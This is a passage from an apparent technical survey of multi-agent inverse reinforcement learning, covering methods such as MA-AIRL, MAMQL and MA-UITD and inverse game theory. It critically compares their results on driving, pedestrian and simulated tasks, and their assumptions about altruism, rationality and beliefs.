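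If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the analyst can do this by matching averages. Suppose the recorded driver keeps larger gaps than the model predicts with the current weights. The analyst raises the weight on gaps, predicts again, and keeps adjusting until the average features of the predicted trajectories equal those of the recorded trajectories. Many distributions over trajectories would match these averages, and the formula gives the one with the most entropy, a measure of randomness.

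A noisy model can explain a record that contains mistakes, which would have zero probability under a model of perfect choice. The noisy model also rules out the all-zero reward for most records, because an expert with no preferences would act at random. However, other rewards may still fit equally well.

The hard part is computing $Z_\theta$, which sums over all possible trajectories. An expert with four actions at each step has about $10^{30}$ trajectories of 50 steps. Dynamic programming avoids listing them all, but it needs the transition probabilities, works only for small problems, and has to run again whenever the parameters change. With continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral that usually has no exact formula.

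With several experts, the probability of an expert's trajectory also depends on how the others behave. The natural extension treats every expert as a noisy decision-maker in the MDP induced by the others' noisy policies. *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games* (Mehr, Wang and Schwager, 2021) defines the resulting equilibrium for continuous actions and proves that it is the same as a Nash equilibrium of an altered game, in which each player also gets a bonus for the entropy of their own policy. It is a form of logit quantal response equilibrium with everyone's precision set to 1, so the analyst doesn't estimate how noisy each person is. The analyst has to solve a game, instead of a single-person problem, whenever the parameters change.

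### Learning with a simulator

An analyst can avoid solving the game repeatedly by training policies in a simulator until they behave like the experts. The simulator only has to produce the next state, so the analyst needs no formula for the transition probabilities.

Song, Ren and colleagues (2018) did this with MA-GAIL in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Each expert has a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish the expert's recorded actions from those of a learned policy. The policy is meanwhile trained to produce actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. An analyst who knows that the experts share one goal can use a single discriminator for all of them.

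Song and colleagues also trained agents one at a time, with the other agents copied from the demonstrations, much as IESAR does. In a version of Keep-Away, each trained player faced an adversary that had learned by copying. The player earned 24.2 on average if it had also learned by copying, 26.2 if it had trained alone and 28.7 if it had trained jointly. Simulated two-legged robots also learned to carry a long plank, using ten demonstrations on smooth ground, and then had to carry it over bumps. They failed 26% of the time with MA-GAIL and 40% with copying, but MA-GAIL had the advantage of practising on the bumpy ground.

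MA-GAIL is of little use for learning what the experts want. If training succeeds, the discriminator can no longer distinguish the policies from the experts, so it outputs 0.5 for good and bad actions alike.

Yu and colleagues designed MA-AIRL to preserve the reward. It uses a new solution concept, the logistic stochastic best-response equilibrium. Suppose the players in a one-shot game take turns revising their actions. Each responds to the others' current actions, choosing better responses more often according to the logit formula. After enough turns, each joint action occurs with a stable frequency, and these frequencies are the equilibrium. In longer games, Yu and colleagues apply the same process to long-run values, working back from the last stage.

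Unlike players in quantal response equilibrium, these players respond to what the others are actually doing, so their actions can be correlated. In Chicken with a precision of 1, exactly one driver goes straight about 84% of the time, and both go straight and crash about once in 19,000 rounds. Under quantal response with the same precision, exactly one driver goes straight about 35% of the time, and they crash about 5% of the time.

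The stable frequencies rarely have a formula, so the analyst can't directly calculate how likely the recorded joint actions are. Yu and colleagues replace this joint likelihood with a product of each player's probability of acting as they did, given what the others did:

$$\prod_i \pi_i(a_i\mid a_{-i},s),\qquad \pi_i(a_i\mid a_{-i},s)\propto\exp\big(\lambda\,Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big)$$

They prove that, with enough data, maximising the product gives the same parameters as maximising the joint likelihood, provided the experts play this equilibrium.

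That condition matters. For the earlier record in which each driver independently goes straight 22% of the time, the product implies a crash cost of about 2.3, compared with 4.5 under Nash equilibrium and 10 under quantal response. A driver who could see the other's choice and still often went straight when the other did would seem not to mind crashing much, but drivers who choose at the same moment cannot see each other's choices.

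MA-AIRL also changes the discriminator, which now contains a function $f_i$:

$$D_i=\frac{\exp f_i(s,a)}{\exp f_i(s,a)+\pi_i(a_i\mid s)}$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the learned policy. When it matches the expert's policy, $D_i$ is again 0.5 everywhere, but $f_i$ must now equal $\log\pi_i$, so $f_i$ is still higher for actions the expert prefers. Yu and colleagues split $f_i$ into a reward estimate and a term for the change in the state's value, so that the estimate leaves out an action's later benefits. In a simulated competitive game, the inferred rewards had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true ones, compared with 0.45 for MA-GAIL. In a cooperative task, MA-GAIL's correlation started high and fell sharply during training.

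Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, return to players who respond to averages. Their method, MAMQL, learns $\bar Q_i(s,a_i)$ for each expert, which is the long-run value of the expert's own action averaged over the others' policies. This is the value function of one noisy decision-maker in an induced MDP. Haynam and colleagues could therefore adapt a single-agent method, IQ-Learn, which fits the values to the demonstrations without a discriminator. The values imply an average reward for each action,

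$$\bar R_i(s,a_i)=\bar Q_i(s,a_i)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_i(s')]$$

where $V_i$ includes the entropy bonus. A separate network then looks for a joint reward $R_i(s,a)$ with these averages. As in the earlier Chicken example, many joint rewards have the same averages. MAMQL can therefore learn the right policies and the wrong joint rewards.

The table gives average returns in three simulated tasks. In Gems, two players collect gems of their own colour, or earn six times as much by standing on purple gems at the same time. In Overcooked, two cooks make soup together. The third task has four cars at an intersection.

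| | Gems | Overcooked | Four cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| Copying | 4.45 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| IQ-Learn, each expert separately | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| IQ-Learn with joint actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |

The separate version of IQ-Learn also gave each expert an individual reward, so its poor results suggest that modelling the interaction helped. The four-car result is the most interesting, because most other tests of these methods have only two players. However, all the experts were computer policies, and the largest set of demonstrations had 70,000 steps. MAMQL also needed between 4,000 and 13,000 practice episodes, though fewer than the other multi-agent methods needed.

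### Continuous movement

Mehr and colleagues' method needs no practice and handles continuous actions such as acceleration, but the analyst has to know the dynamics. It builds on a special case with an exact solution. In this case, the next state is a linear function of the current state and all players' actions, plus normally distributed noise, and each player has a quadratic cost (a negative reward). The probability of a noisy player's action is then proportional to the exponential of a negative quadratic, so the actions follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. For example, if an action $a$ costs $\tfrac12 k(a-a^*)^2$, the player's actions have mean $a^*$ and variance $1/k$. A larger $k$ penalizes mistakes more and makes the player more consistent, with a fourfold increase halving the standard deviation.

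The algorithm finds everybody's policy by working backward:

1. At the last step, each player's best mean action depends on the others' mean actions. These conditions are linear equations, and solving them together gives everybody's mean action.
2. With these policies, each player's expected remaining cost is again a quadratic function of the state.
3. The algorithm adds this to the cost of the step before and repeats the calculation until it reaches the first step.

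Real dynamics are seldom linear and real costs are seldom quadratic, so the algorithm approximates them that way around a guessed path. It solves the resulting game to get a new path, then repeats both steps around that path until the path stops changing.

Mehr and colleagues infer the costs by matching features one person at a time. After adjusting one person's weights, the algorithm solves the game again before adjusting the next person's, because the change affects everybody's behaviour.

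Mehr and colleagues compared the method with continuous inverse optimal control, which infers each agent's costs separately and treats the other agents as moving obstacles. In simulations with two and three agents, the joint method was much better at reproducing how closely agents followed their planned paths and how near they came to one another. The single-agent method was slightly better at reproducing control effort in one of the three-agent tests. The setup favoured the joint method because the demonstrations came from the equilibrium it assumes. To save computation, they also cut the trajectories into shorter sections for the single-agent method, which may have hidden some of the interaction.

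They then studied 87 recorded merges at one highway on-ramp in China. The model treated the car ahead of the merging car as an obstacle, so the game had two players, the merging car and the car behind it. The joint method predicted positions better than the single-agent method and about as well as the intelligent driver model, a hand-designed car-following formula that Mehr and colleagues fitted to the same data. The table compares the predicted averages with the recorded ones.

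| | Recorded | Joint | Single-agent | Hand-designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging car's speed (m/s) | 3.27 | 3.37 | 2.95 | 2.88 |
| Following car's speed (m/s) | 2.89 | 2.59 | 2.41 | 2.57 |
| Merging car to car ahead (m) | 7.77 | 7.44 | 8.04 | 7.95 |
| Merging car to following car (m) | 7.45 | 8.72 | 7.01 | 6.84 |

The joint method was the most accurate on both speeds but the least accurate on both distances, including the distance between the two cars whose interaction it modelled. Mehr and colleagues suggest that distances are more uncertain than speeds. Even so, one would expect a joint model to help most with the distance between two interacting cars.

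*General-Sum Multi-Agent Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (Neumeyer, Oliehoek and Gavrila, 2021) shows when it matters that a single-agent method treats other agents as obstacles. The paper's method uses similar approximations, but makes them around the recorded trajectories. It chooses the rewards that make the recorded actions most likely, so it doesn't have to search for new equilibrium paths.

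In the first test, two simulated agents cross paths, and the analyst has to infer only how much each dislikes being close to the other. The true weight is −8 for both agents. The joint method estimated −7.1 and −7.3, while the single-agent method estimated −6.1 and −6.3. Both methods predicted the movements well.

In another test, one agent leads the other. Agent 2 likes being near agent 1, and agent 1 gets a reward when agent 2 reaches a certain place, so agent 1 goes there and agent 2 follows. The true weight on agent 1's goal is 25. The joint method estimated 23.9, but the single-agent method left the weight at 0 because it treats agent 2's path as fixed, which means nothing agent 1 does can affect where agent 2 ends up.

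The joint method is less accurate when the true rewards aren't quadratic. With a bell-shaped reward for being close, it estimated agent 1's weight at 34.3 instead of 25, but its predictions were almost as good as those from the true rewards.

The single-agent method fails in the leading test because it treats agent 2's path as fixed, not because it solves a separate problem for each expert. An induced MDP also solves a separate problem for each expert, but it fixes agent 2's policy instead of its path. That policy is to follow, so agent 1 can still lead. Neither Neumeyer and colleagues nor Mehr and colleagues tested an induced MDP. Their results are good evidence that an analyst needs to model people's reactions, but not that the analyst has to infer their rewards together.

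### Learning from recordings alone

Zhang and colleagues developed MA-UITD for animal experiments, where a realistic simulator is often hard to build. It needs only recordings. It assumes that each agent's reward is a weighted sum of features of the state that follows an action, $R_i=w_i^{\top}\Phi(s')$. The method estimates what it calls successor features, the discounted total of each feature that an agent can expect after an action:

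$$\bar\Psi_i(s,a_i)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1})\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ a_{i,0}=a_i\Big]$$

The value of the action is then $w_i^{\top}\bar\Psi_i(s,a_i)$. Suppose going left gives a mouse a total of 4 for being near food and 1 for being near its partner, while going right gives 1 for food and 5 for the partner. A mouse that cares only about food goes left, and one that cares only about company goes right, although both expect the same consequences from each action.

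Training combines two conditions. Recorded actions should have higher values than alternatives, which the method takes from other moments in the record when actions are continuous. The successor features should also be consistent from one step to the next:

$$\bar\Psi_i(s,a_i)\approx\Phi(s')+\gamma\,\bar\Psi_i(s',a_i')$$

Each recorded step includes the effects of the other agents' actions, so averaging over the record also averages over their behaviour. The analyst needs no separate model of the other agents, but must assume that each agent expects the others to act as they do in the record. Because each agent's values take the others' behaviour as given, MA-UITD is close to solving one induced problem per expert. The agents share only the features $\Phi$, which the method also learns.

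Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three two-agent games. In Simple Spread, the agents cooperate to cover two landmarks. In Simple Push, an adversary tries to keep the other agent away from a landmark. The third game is a version of Gems. The table gives the correlation between inferred and true rewards when agents choose from a fixed list of actions.

| | Simple Spread | Simple Push, adversary | Simple Push, other player | Gems |
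|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-AIRL | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| MAMQL | −0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| MA-UITD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

MAMQL's results in Simple Push show that a policy's good play is weak evidence that the inferred rewards are correct. The player trying to reach the landmark earned −7.44 with MAMQL's policy, close to the expert's −7.23, but the inferred reward had no correlation with the true one. In Haynam and colleagues' experiments, MAMQL recovered rewards much better than MA-AIRL, but here it did worse in every column. The two studies used different measures and mostly different games, so neither ranking is likely to hold generally.

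The Gems demonstrations are a harder test than the others because half came from cooperative experts and half from competitive ones, while most of these methods assume that a single equilibrium produced all the demonstrations. Purple gems made up 50% of the gems collected by the experts, 45% with MA-UITD and 0% with MA-AIRL. MAMQL averaged 51%, but its share varied much more between runs.

With continuous actions, MA-UITD's correlation was 0.83 in Simple Spread but only 0.34 for the adversary in Simple Push. The adversary's learned policy also did much worse than the expert's. Zhang and colleagues didn't test any other method with continuous actions. The mouse recordings have no true rewards to compare with.

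### Pedestrians at a busy intersection

*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (Chandra, Karnan and colleagues, 2024) applies Mehr and colleagues' approach to real crowds. Each pedestrian has their own weights on distance to their goal, distance to other people and the effort of changing how they move.

The approach requires known dynamics, but nobody has exact equations for how a person walks. Chandra and colleagues assume that pedestrians keep a constant velocity, which earlier work had found accurate enough for prediction. This assumption causes a numerical problem along nearly straight paths, where the approximate cost is almost flat, so $k$ in the earlier example is close to zero and the variance $1/k$ is very large. If $k$ is negative, there is no normal distribution. With several dimensions of movement, $k$ becomes a matrix and the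 same problem arises.

Chandra and colleagues solve this with a conditioning step, which adds an amount to the diagonal of the matrix. If $k$ is 0.01, the variance is 100, and adding 1 to $k$ reduces it to about 1. The solver then works, but the simulated pedestrians act less randomly than the fitted model implies. They call this a trade-off between tractability and rationality. They chose the amount heuristically and leave open how much it can change the predicted behaviour. Their published formula also seems inconsistent with their explanation, because it adds the amount to the variances instead of to $k$, which would make behaviour more random.

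They collected a new dataset, Speedway, with a laser scanner at a busy campus intersection. After filtering, it contained 20 paths, five in each of four directions. They turned these into 500 sets of three people by combining one path from each of three different directions in every possible way. Unless all 20 people crossed at the same time, many of these sets combine people who never met, so their paths contain no information about how they would have reacted to each other.

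The table compares the joint method with single-agent maximum-entropy IRL and two neural-network predictors on Speedway and on ETH/UCY, a set of five recordings of sparser crowds. The ETH/UCY figures are averages over the five recordings. Each cell gives the average distance in metres between the predicted and recorded positions, followed by the distance at the end of the path.

| | Speedway | ETH/UCY |
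|---|---|---|
| Single-agent IRL | 0.40 / 0.80 | 0.52 / 1.17 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.29 / 0.75 | 0.20 / 0.40 |
| Expert-Goals | 0.29 / 0.69 | 0.19 / 0.36 |
| Joint method | 0.26 / 0.60 | 0.22 / 0.36 |

The joint method came first on Speedway, ahead of single-agent IRL and seven neural-network predictors. Chandra and colleagues rank it third on ETH/UCY, but their averages include Speedway, and their ranking excludes methods they couldn't run on Speedway. On the five sparser recordings alone, four of the ranked methods had lower average errors than the joint method, though none had a lower final error. Two of the excluded methods also had lower average errors. The joint method came first on another dataset, SCAND, and third on JRDB, where the two better methods also used data on people's body poses.

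Speedway may favour a simple model, because the neural networks had at most 20 different paths to learn from, while the joint method has only a few weights to estimate for each person. If Chandra and colleagues divided the 500 sets at random, the same paths would appear in both the training and test data.

Their abstract says that the joint method improved on single-agent IRL more than twofold on Speedway, but their figures give a factor of about 1.5 for the average error and 1.3 for the final error. The factor exceeds 2 only on ETH/UCY. If the improvement came mainly from modelling interactions, it should have been larger on Speedway, where the crowd is denser and people interact more.

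### Individual rewards or joint modelling?

A different explanation is that the single-agent method gave everyone the same reward, while the joint method gave each person their own. Some people hurry and others want more space, so individual rewards could improve predictions even if nobody reacted to anyone else. To separate the two causes, Chandra and colleagues would need two more models:

| | A separate problem for each person | One joint game |
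|---|---|---|
| Same reward for everyone | Tested: 0.40 m on Speedway | Not tested |
| Individual rewards | Not tested | Tested: 0.26 m on Speedway |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of individual rewards, and comparing the columns would show the effect of joint modelling. If individual rewards with separate problems gave an error of 0.27 metres, for example, the joint game would have contributed almost nothing. All four models should use the same features and assumptions about movement. Researchers should test them on encounters not used for fitting, because models with individual rewards have more parameters and will almost always fit the original data better.

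Mehr, Neumeyer, Haynam and their colleagues gave each agent an individual reward in their single-agent comparisons, so their results are better evidence for modelling interaction. Of the three studies, only Mehr and colleagues' used recordings of people, and only in a two-player game. Single-agent comparisons for crowds should also let the other pedestrians react, as IESAR does, instead of moving them along fixed paths. Recordings of three or more people who actually met could test a model with a separate game for each pair, which none of these studies included.

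## Assumptions about how the experts reason about one another

The inferred rewards also depend on a theory of how people choose, whether the analyst fits one large game or many small ones. Suppose a driver yields in 73% of encounters where a road narrows to one lane. The analyst wants to know $\Delta$, how much the driver prefers yielding to going, averaged over what the other drivers do.

If the driver is mixing exactly as in a Nash equilibrium, the two actions must be worth the same, so $\Delta=0$. If the driver instead makes noisy logistic choices with precision $\lambda$, the odds of yielding are $e^{\lambda\Delta}$, and

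$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{0.73}{0.27}\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}$$

$\Delta$ is 1 at a precision of 1 and 0.2 at a precision of 5. A $\Delta$ of 1 need not mean that the driver gains personally. If a driver gives the other driver's payoff half the weight of their own, and yielding lowers their own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 4, then $\Delta=-1+0.5\times 4=1$. An analyst who assumes the driver is selfish would wrongly conclude that yielding raises the driver's own payoff.

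$\Delta$ is an average over one partner's actions in a pairwise model and over everybody's in a joint model. The analyst learns the same thing about $\Delta$ from the 73% in both, so adding players doesn't show which theory is right.

A driver's choice also depends on what they expect the other driver to do. In Chicken with an unknown crash cost $c$, if a driver expects the other to go straight with probability $q$, the expected payoff from swerving is $qc-1$ higher than from going straight. The table extends the earlier crash-cost example to drivers who reason only one or two steps ahead, with each driver independently swerving 73% of the time.

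| Theory | Expected chance that the other goes | Inferred crash cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 27%, as in the record | 3.7 |
| Quantal response, precision 1 | 27%, as in the record | 7.4 |
| One step of reasoning, precision 1 | 50%, a random choice | 4 |
| Two steps of reasoning, precision 1 | The choice of a one-step driver | No cost fits |

The last theory fails because a larger crash penalty makes the imagined one-step driver more cautious, which makes going straight safer. A two-step driver would therefore swerve at most about 53% of the time. The five equilibrium concepts of Lin and colleagues and the logistic best responses in MA-AIRL also change the inferred rewards by changing what the analyst assumes the players respond to.

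### Limited depth of reasoning

Level-k models replace the correct expectations of an equilibrium with a few steps of reasoning. A level-0 player ignores other people's reasoning, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player responds to level-1 players, and so on. Tian and colleagues infer each driver's level together with the rewards, using a noisy version of this model. Their level-0 driver maximises immediate reward and treats other cars as stationary objects. The algorithm repeats three steps:

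1. Using the current reward weights, it computes a policy for each driver at each level. A level needs only the policies from the level below, so this is a series of single-agent problems with no equilibrium to find.
2. It estimates the drivers' levels in each recorded interaction. All levels start out equally likely. After each action, the algorithm multiplies a level's probability by the chance that a driver at that level would have acted that way, then rescales.
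3. It adjusts the reward weights to make the recorded actions more likely, averaging over the possible levels.

Tian and colleagues compared this method with two alternatives. One assumes that everybody reasons one step ahead. The other names a leader and a follower in advance and gives each driver the other's recorded path. They used a simulated game of Pac-Man, in which a ghost tries to stop the other player collecting dots, and a simulated merge, in which drivers weigh progress, comfort and safety. Each test had 30 interactions between agents that reasoned at various levels. The inferred weights correlated strongly with the true ones, but Tian and colleagues call the comparison mainly a sanity check, because the simulated agents reasoned exactly as the method assumes.

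They then used recordings of real merges, 30 for training and 15 for testing.

| | Levels inferred | Everybody one step | Leader and follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the recorded paths | 10.86 | 17.38 | 24.02 |
| Decisions to yield or not predicted correctly | 93% | 73% | 60% |
| Merging driver's priorities | Progress, comfort and safety | Safety and comfort | Safety and comfort |
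| Other driver's priorities | Progress and comfort | Safety and comfort | Safety in some runs, progress in others |

The percentages match 14, 11 and 9 correct predictions out of 15. If Tian and colleagues scored each interaction once, the lead over the one-step model is only three interactions and could be due to chance. The difference in the paths also favors the higher-scoring model, though. In one test interaction, both real drivers accelerated at first, while the one-step model produced a standoff in which both tried to yield.

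The last two rows are the clearest evidence from real people that the theory affects the inferred motives. All three methods used the same merges and features but gave different answers about whether the driver already in the lane cares much about safety. Tian and colleagues favour their own answer partly because it fits the intuition that drivers with right of way leave safety to others. The better predictions on new merges are a stronger argument than that intuition, which is weak support.

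The method also assumes that a driver's level of reasoning stays fixed during an interaction. Tian and colleagues noticed that real drivers sometimes seemed to compete for the higher level at the start of a merge. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) used 93,460 human decisions in one-shot games whose payoffs the researchers knew. Models that let noise or depth of reasoning vary from game to game predicted choices better than a model that fixed both, so an analyst can't assume that a level estimated at a merge also applies at a roundabout.

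Sometimes behaviour doesn't reveal a player's level. In an example from *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), two players divide $q$ items. If a level-0 player proposes to take $s$, a level-1 player responds with $q-s$, and a level-2 player responds to that with $q-(q-s)=s$. Levels 0 and 2 make the same proposal whatever the players' preferences. Chicken has a similar cycle if drivers always choose the best response. A level-1 driver swerves against a random opponent, so a level-2 driver goes straight and a level-3 driver swerves.

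### Uncertainty about partners

People who have just met may not know what the others want. MIRL-ToM, the method in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, starts with a list of profiles, each a reward function a teammate might plausibly have. Each team member assigns a probability to every profile and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each of the teammate's actions. The method then infers the member's reward by maximum-entropy IRL, simulating the teammate according to the member's beliefs.

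The researchers tested it on a simulated search-and-rescue task with a medic and an explorer. Both could search for victims, but only the medic could treat them, and the two had to be in the same place to evacuate anyone. The simulated experts knew each other's rewards. The researchers recorded 16 runs of 25 steps and analysed them several times, changing only what they assumed each expert believed about the other. The table shows the explorer's inferred weights.

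| Assumed belief about the medic | Going to the medic when called | Searching | Evacuating |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights, for comparison | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Knows the medic's true reward | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Learns among true, opposite and random profiles | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Learns among random, task-only and social-only profiles | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Believes the medic has opposite goals | No stable answer | No stable answer | No stable answer |

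The same runs make the explorer look almost indifferent to the medic's calls under one assumption and mainly concerned with them under another. The three sets of weights still produce almost the same behaviour. Their action probabilities differ from the expert's by only 0.02 to 0.04, on a measure where an explorer with opposite goals scores 0.32. Assuming the correct belief didn't give the most accurate weights, so some of the error comes from ordinary ambiguity in the rewards.

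The researchers conclude that the choice of profiles is crucial, and suggest adding each round of inferred rewards to the list and repeating the analysis. All their experts were simulated, including some who were actually learning about each other. For those experts, the inferred rewards reproduced the behaviour well, but the researchers don't report how close the weights were to the true ones.

*Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) estimates beliefs on a continuous scale instead of using a list of profiles, which can leave out what a person believes. "Level-2" refers to beliefs about other people's objectives, not to two steps of reasoning. Each driver works out a Nash equilibrium of the game they think they are in and plays their own part of it. With $n$ drivers, the analyst must infer $n^2$ sets of parameters instead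 of $n$, or 100 instead of 10 for ten drivers.

In a simulated example by Khan and colleagues, two cars block each other because each driver is wrong about which lane the other wants. An observer who assumes that the drivers know each other's goals may conclude that both want to stay where they are. The researchers compared a method that makes this assumption with their own, which allows for mistaken beliefs, as the interaction unfolded. At first, both methods wrongly placed the drivers' targets near the middle of the road, and the new method also got their beliefs wrong. By the end, both methods had found the right lanes, so allowing for mistaken beliefs did not improve the final estimate of what the drivers wanted. It did explain the deadlock, and the new method recovered one driver's mistaken belief. It never fully recovered the other's, because that belief stopped affecting behaviour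 once the cars had separated.

Khan and colleagues also prove that the inference problem is non-convex even with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. A search can therefore stop at a local optimum that is the wrong explanation, as it did early in the lane change.

### Concern for others

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, separate what people want for themselves from how much they care about others. In a group $g$ of $n$ people, person $i$ acts on the reward

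$$R_{g,i}(s,a)=r_i(s,a_i)+\frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\in g,\,k\neq i}r_k(s,a_k)$$

Here $r_i$ is the personal reward and $\alpha_i$ is the altruism level. A selfish person has $\alpha_i=0$, and a person with a negative value wants others to do badly. If everybody has $\alpha_i=-1$, the game is zero-sum. If everybody has $\alpha_i=n-1$, they all maximise the group's total. Personal rewards depend only on the state and the person's own action, so one person affects another's personal reward only through the state, as when a driver leaves the road clear for another.

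Data from a single group generally can't separate $\alpha_i$ from $r_i$, because changing one can offset a change in the other. Observing the same expert with a different partner helps. Suppose the driver who yields 73% of the time meets someone who gains nothing from going first. If yielding brings the driver a selfish gain of 1, the driver still yields 73% of the time. If yielding brings a selfish loss of 1 and the driver's altruism level is 0.5, $\Delta$ falls from 1 to −1 and the driver yields only 27% of the time.

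Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this for players in quantal response equilibrium with known precision. If the analyst observes each person in two groups, and the other members behave differently enough between the groups to change the consequences of that person's actions, then the altruism levels are exactly identifiable and the personal rewards are identifiable up to a constant. One extra person is enough to form the groups. In a two-player game, for example, three people can play in all three possible pairs.

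Their main method doesn't require exact equilibrium. It first estimates which policies are plausible given the recorded behaviour, then gives more weight to rewards under which those policies are close to noisy best responses. It was tested in random simulated games where four agents played in groups of three. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, and with the same total amount of data, its error in estimating altruism was 0.024 with all four groups and 0.352 with one group. A second method, which does assume quantal response equilibrium, had an error of 0.059 with one group. Its assumption was true in this test, and its priors probably ruled out many of the rewards that would otherwise have fitted the data. This second method became less reliable in four-player games.

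If a method confuses altruism with personal reward, artificial partners built from its results can fail to help, as happened in a simulated kitchen. Three slightly antisocial cooks worked in pairs, and the researchers used the inferred rewards to build artificial partners with any chosen level of altruism. With rewards from the researchers' own method, a more altruistic partner helped the cook about as much as one built from the true rewards. With rewards from MAMQL, which saw only one pair, raising the partner's intended altruism didn't help the cook and sometimes did harm.

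These results assume that the agents know each other's personal rewards and that each agent is equally altruistic towards everyone. Real groups may not meet these assumptions. The second assumption lets the analyst learn about an agent by observing it with different partners. If a driver is kinder to buses than to sports cars, the driver may behave differently towards them because of a change in altruism, and the analyst can no longer treat $\alpha_i$ as fixed.

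### Unknown precision

Most of the noisy models need a value for the precision, which nobody can observe directly. Doubling the rewards and halving the precision fits the record equally well, so a careful driver with little at stake and a careless driver with a lot at stake may both yield 73% of the time.

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) separates the players' rationality parameter $\lambda$ from their payoffs in two-player zero-sum games by fixing the overall size of the rewards. It writes each payoff as a weighted sum of known features, with weights $\theta$. Under quantal response, the log-odds of the players' actions are linear in the payoffs, so a linear regression on the observed log-odds estimates the product $\lambda\theta$. If the analyst assumes that $\theta$ has length 1, the length of the estimated product is $\lambda$ and its direction is $\theta$.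 The features must vary enough for the regression to have one solution, and the players must not choose uniformly at random.

In simulated games with ten actions per player and 10,000 observations, this gave an average error of 0.124 in the weights. A standard method had an error of 0.140 when the assumed precision was the correct value of 0.5, 0.503 when it was 1, and 1.045 when it was 0.25.

Virk and colleagues take these figures as evidence that the precision must be estimated, but nearly all of the extra error is in the overall scale of the weights. Assuming twice the true precision halves every weight, which by itself gives an error of 0.5, and assuming half the true precision doubles every weight, which gives an error of 1. The relative importance of the features, which is often what an analyst cares about, comes out about the same.

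The method also needs a length for $\theta$ to set the scale of the weights, and this test used the correct one. In another test, Virk and colleagues assumed lengths from one tenth of the true length to ten times the true length. The direction of the weights stayed accurate, but the estimated precision was wrong by the same factor as the length. The analyst therefore can't tell how rational somebody is from the record alone, and needs an outside measure of the stakes, such as a known payment.

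Scale matters more when the analyst compares experts. Giving every driver's weights a length of 1 assumes that all drivers care equally strongly, so the results can't show that one driver wants to go first more than another. Measuring altruism also depends on comparing how strongly drivers care, because an altruism level of 0.5 and a partner's gain of 4 have the same effect as a level of 1 and a gain of 2. Villin and Dimitrakakis get a common scale by assuming that all agents are equally noisy.

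### Coordinated play

If a traffic light is red in 73% of encounters and the driver obeys it, the driver yields 73% of the time without choosing at random. Correlated equilibrium implies only that yielding is at least as good as going when the light is red, and that going is at least as good as yielding when it is green. The average preference $\Delta$ could therefore be positive, zero or negative.

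*Computational Rationalization* avoids committing to one reward. Its method, inverse correlated equilibrium (ICE), considers deviations such as "whenever you would take the highway, take the back road". For each deviation $f$, it calculates $r_f$, the average change in features such as travel time and fuel. A prediction $\hat\sigma$ of the players' joint behaviour must satisfy

$$r_f(\hat\sigma)=\sum_g \eta_{fg}\,r_g(\sigma)\quad\text{for every deviation } f$$

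where $\sigma$ is the recorded behaviour and, for each $f$, the weights $\eta_{fg}$ are non-negative and add up to 1. However much the drivers care about time or fuel, no deviation can then be more tempting under the prediction than the most tempting deviation in the record. Many predictions pass this test, so ICE picks the most random one. Its calculations produce a separate set of reward weights for each deviation, which makes it better suited to predicting behaviour than to explaining it. That may be one reason it estimated rewards poorly in the simulated traffic tests of Aguirre Salazar and colleagues.

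In a simulated routing game, seven drivers each chose among four routes, giving 16,384 possible outcomes. ICE came close to its best accuracy with 16 observations, while predictions based on how often each outcome had occurred became more accurate than ICE only after about 10,000. ICE also predicted play better than logistic regression after the researchers added a road, added a driver, made fuel more important or slowed traffic with construction.

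The results for people are more mixed. In a laboratory game, four students repeatedly decided whether to enter a market that became less profitable as more of them entered. ICE predicted their choices better than logistic regression when both methods used only the expected payoffs. When both also used recent choices and rewards, the gap narrowed, and logistic regression predicted better with small samples. Some of what looked like strategic reasoning may have been a response to recent experience.

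The researchers also predicted when six hotel chains would open or close hotels in 40 Texas counties, using 15 years of tax records. Compared with a model that used only the frequency of each outcome, ICE reduced prediction error by 6.3%, single-agent inverse optimal control by 4.3% and logistic regression by 2.6%. The three methods were equally good at predicting whether any chain would act, so ICE's advantage came from predicting which one. ICE and the single-agent method both treated the chains as identical, so individual rewards can't explain this advantage, as they might have explained the joint model's advantage in the pedestrian study by Chandra and colleagues. The hotel result is therefore better evidence that modelling strategic interaction helps, although the improvement is small.

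### More parameters or more bias

Each of these theories adds something the analyst must infer, and changing it can offset a change in the reward. A model with four unknowns (a personal payoff, a payoff for the other driver, an altruism level and a precision) can fit the driver's 73%, a single number, in infinitely many ways. One could reasonably object that the analyst learns nothing about what the driver wants from a model that can fit any behavior.

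A model that leaves out a parameter still assumes a value for it. A model without altruism sets it to zero, and a model without mistaken beliefs assumes that every expert is right about the others. If these assumptions are wrong, the inferred reward will absorb the error, and the quality of the fit won't reveal it. For example, the selfish model fits the altruistic driver's 73% perfectly.

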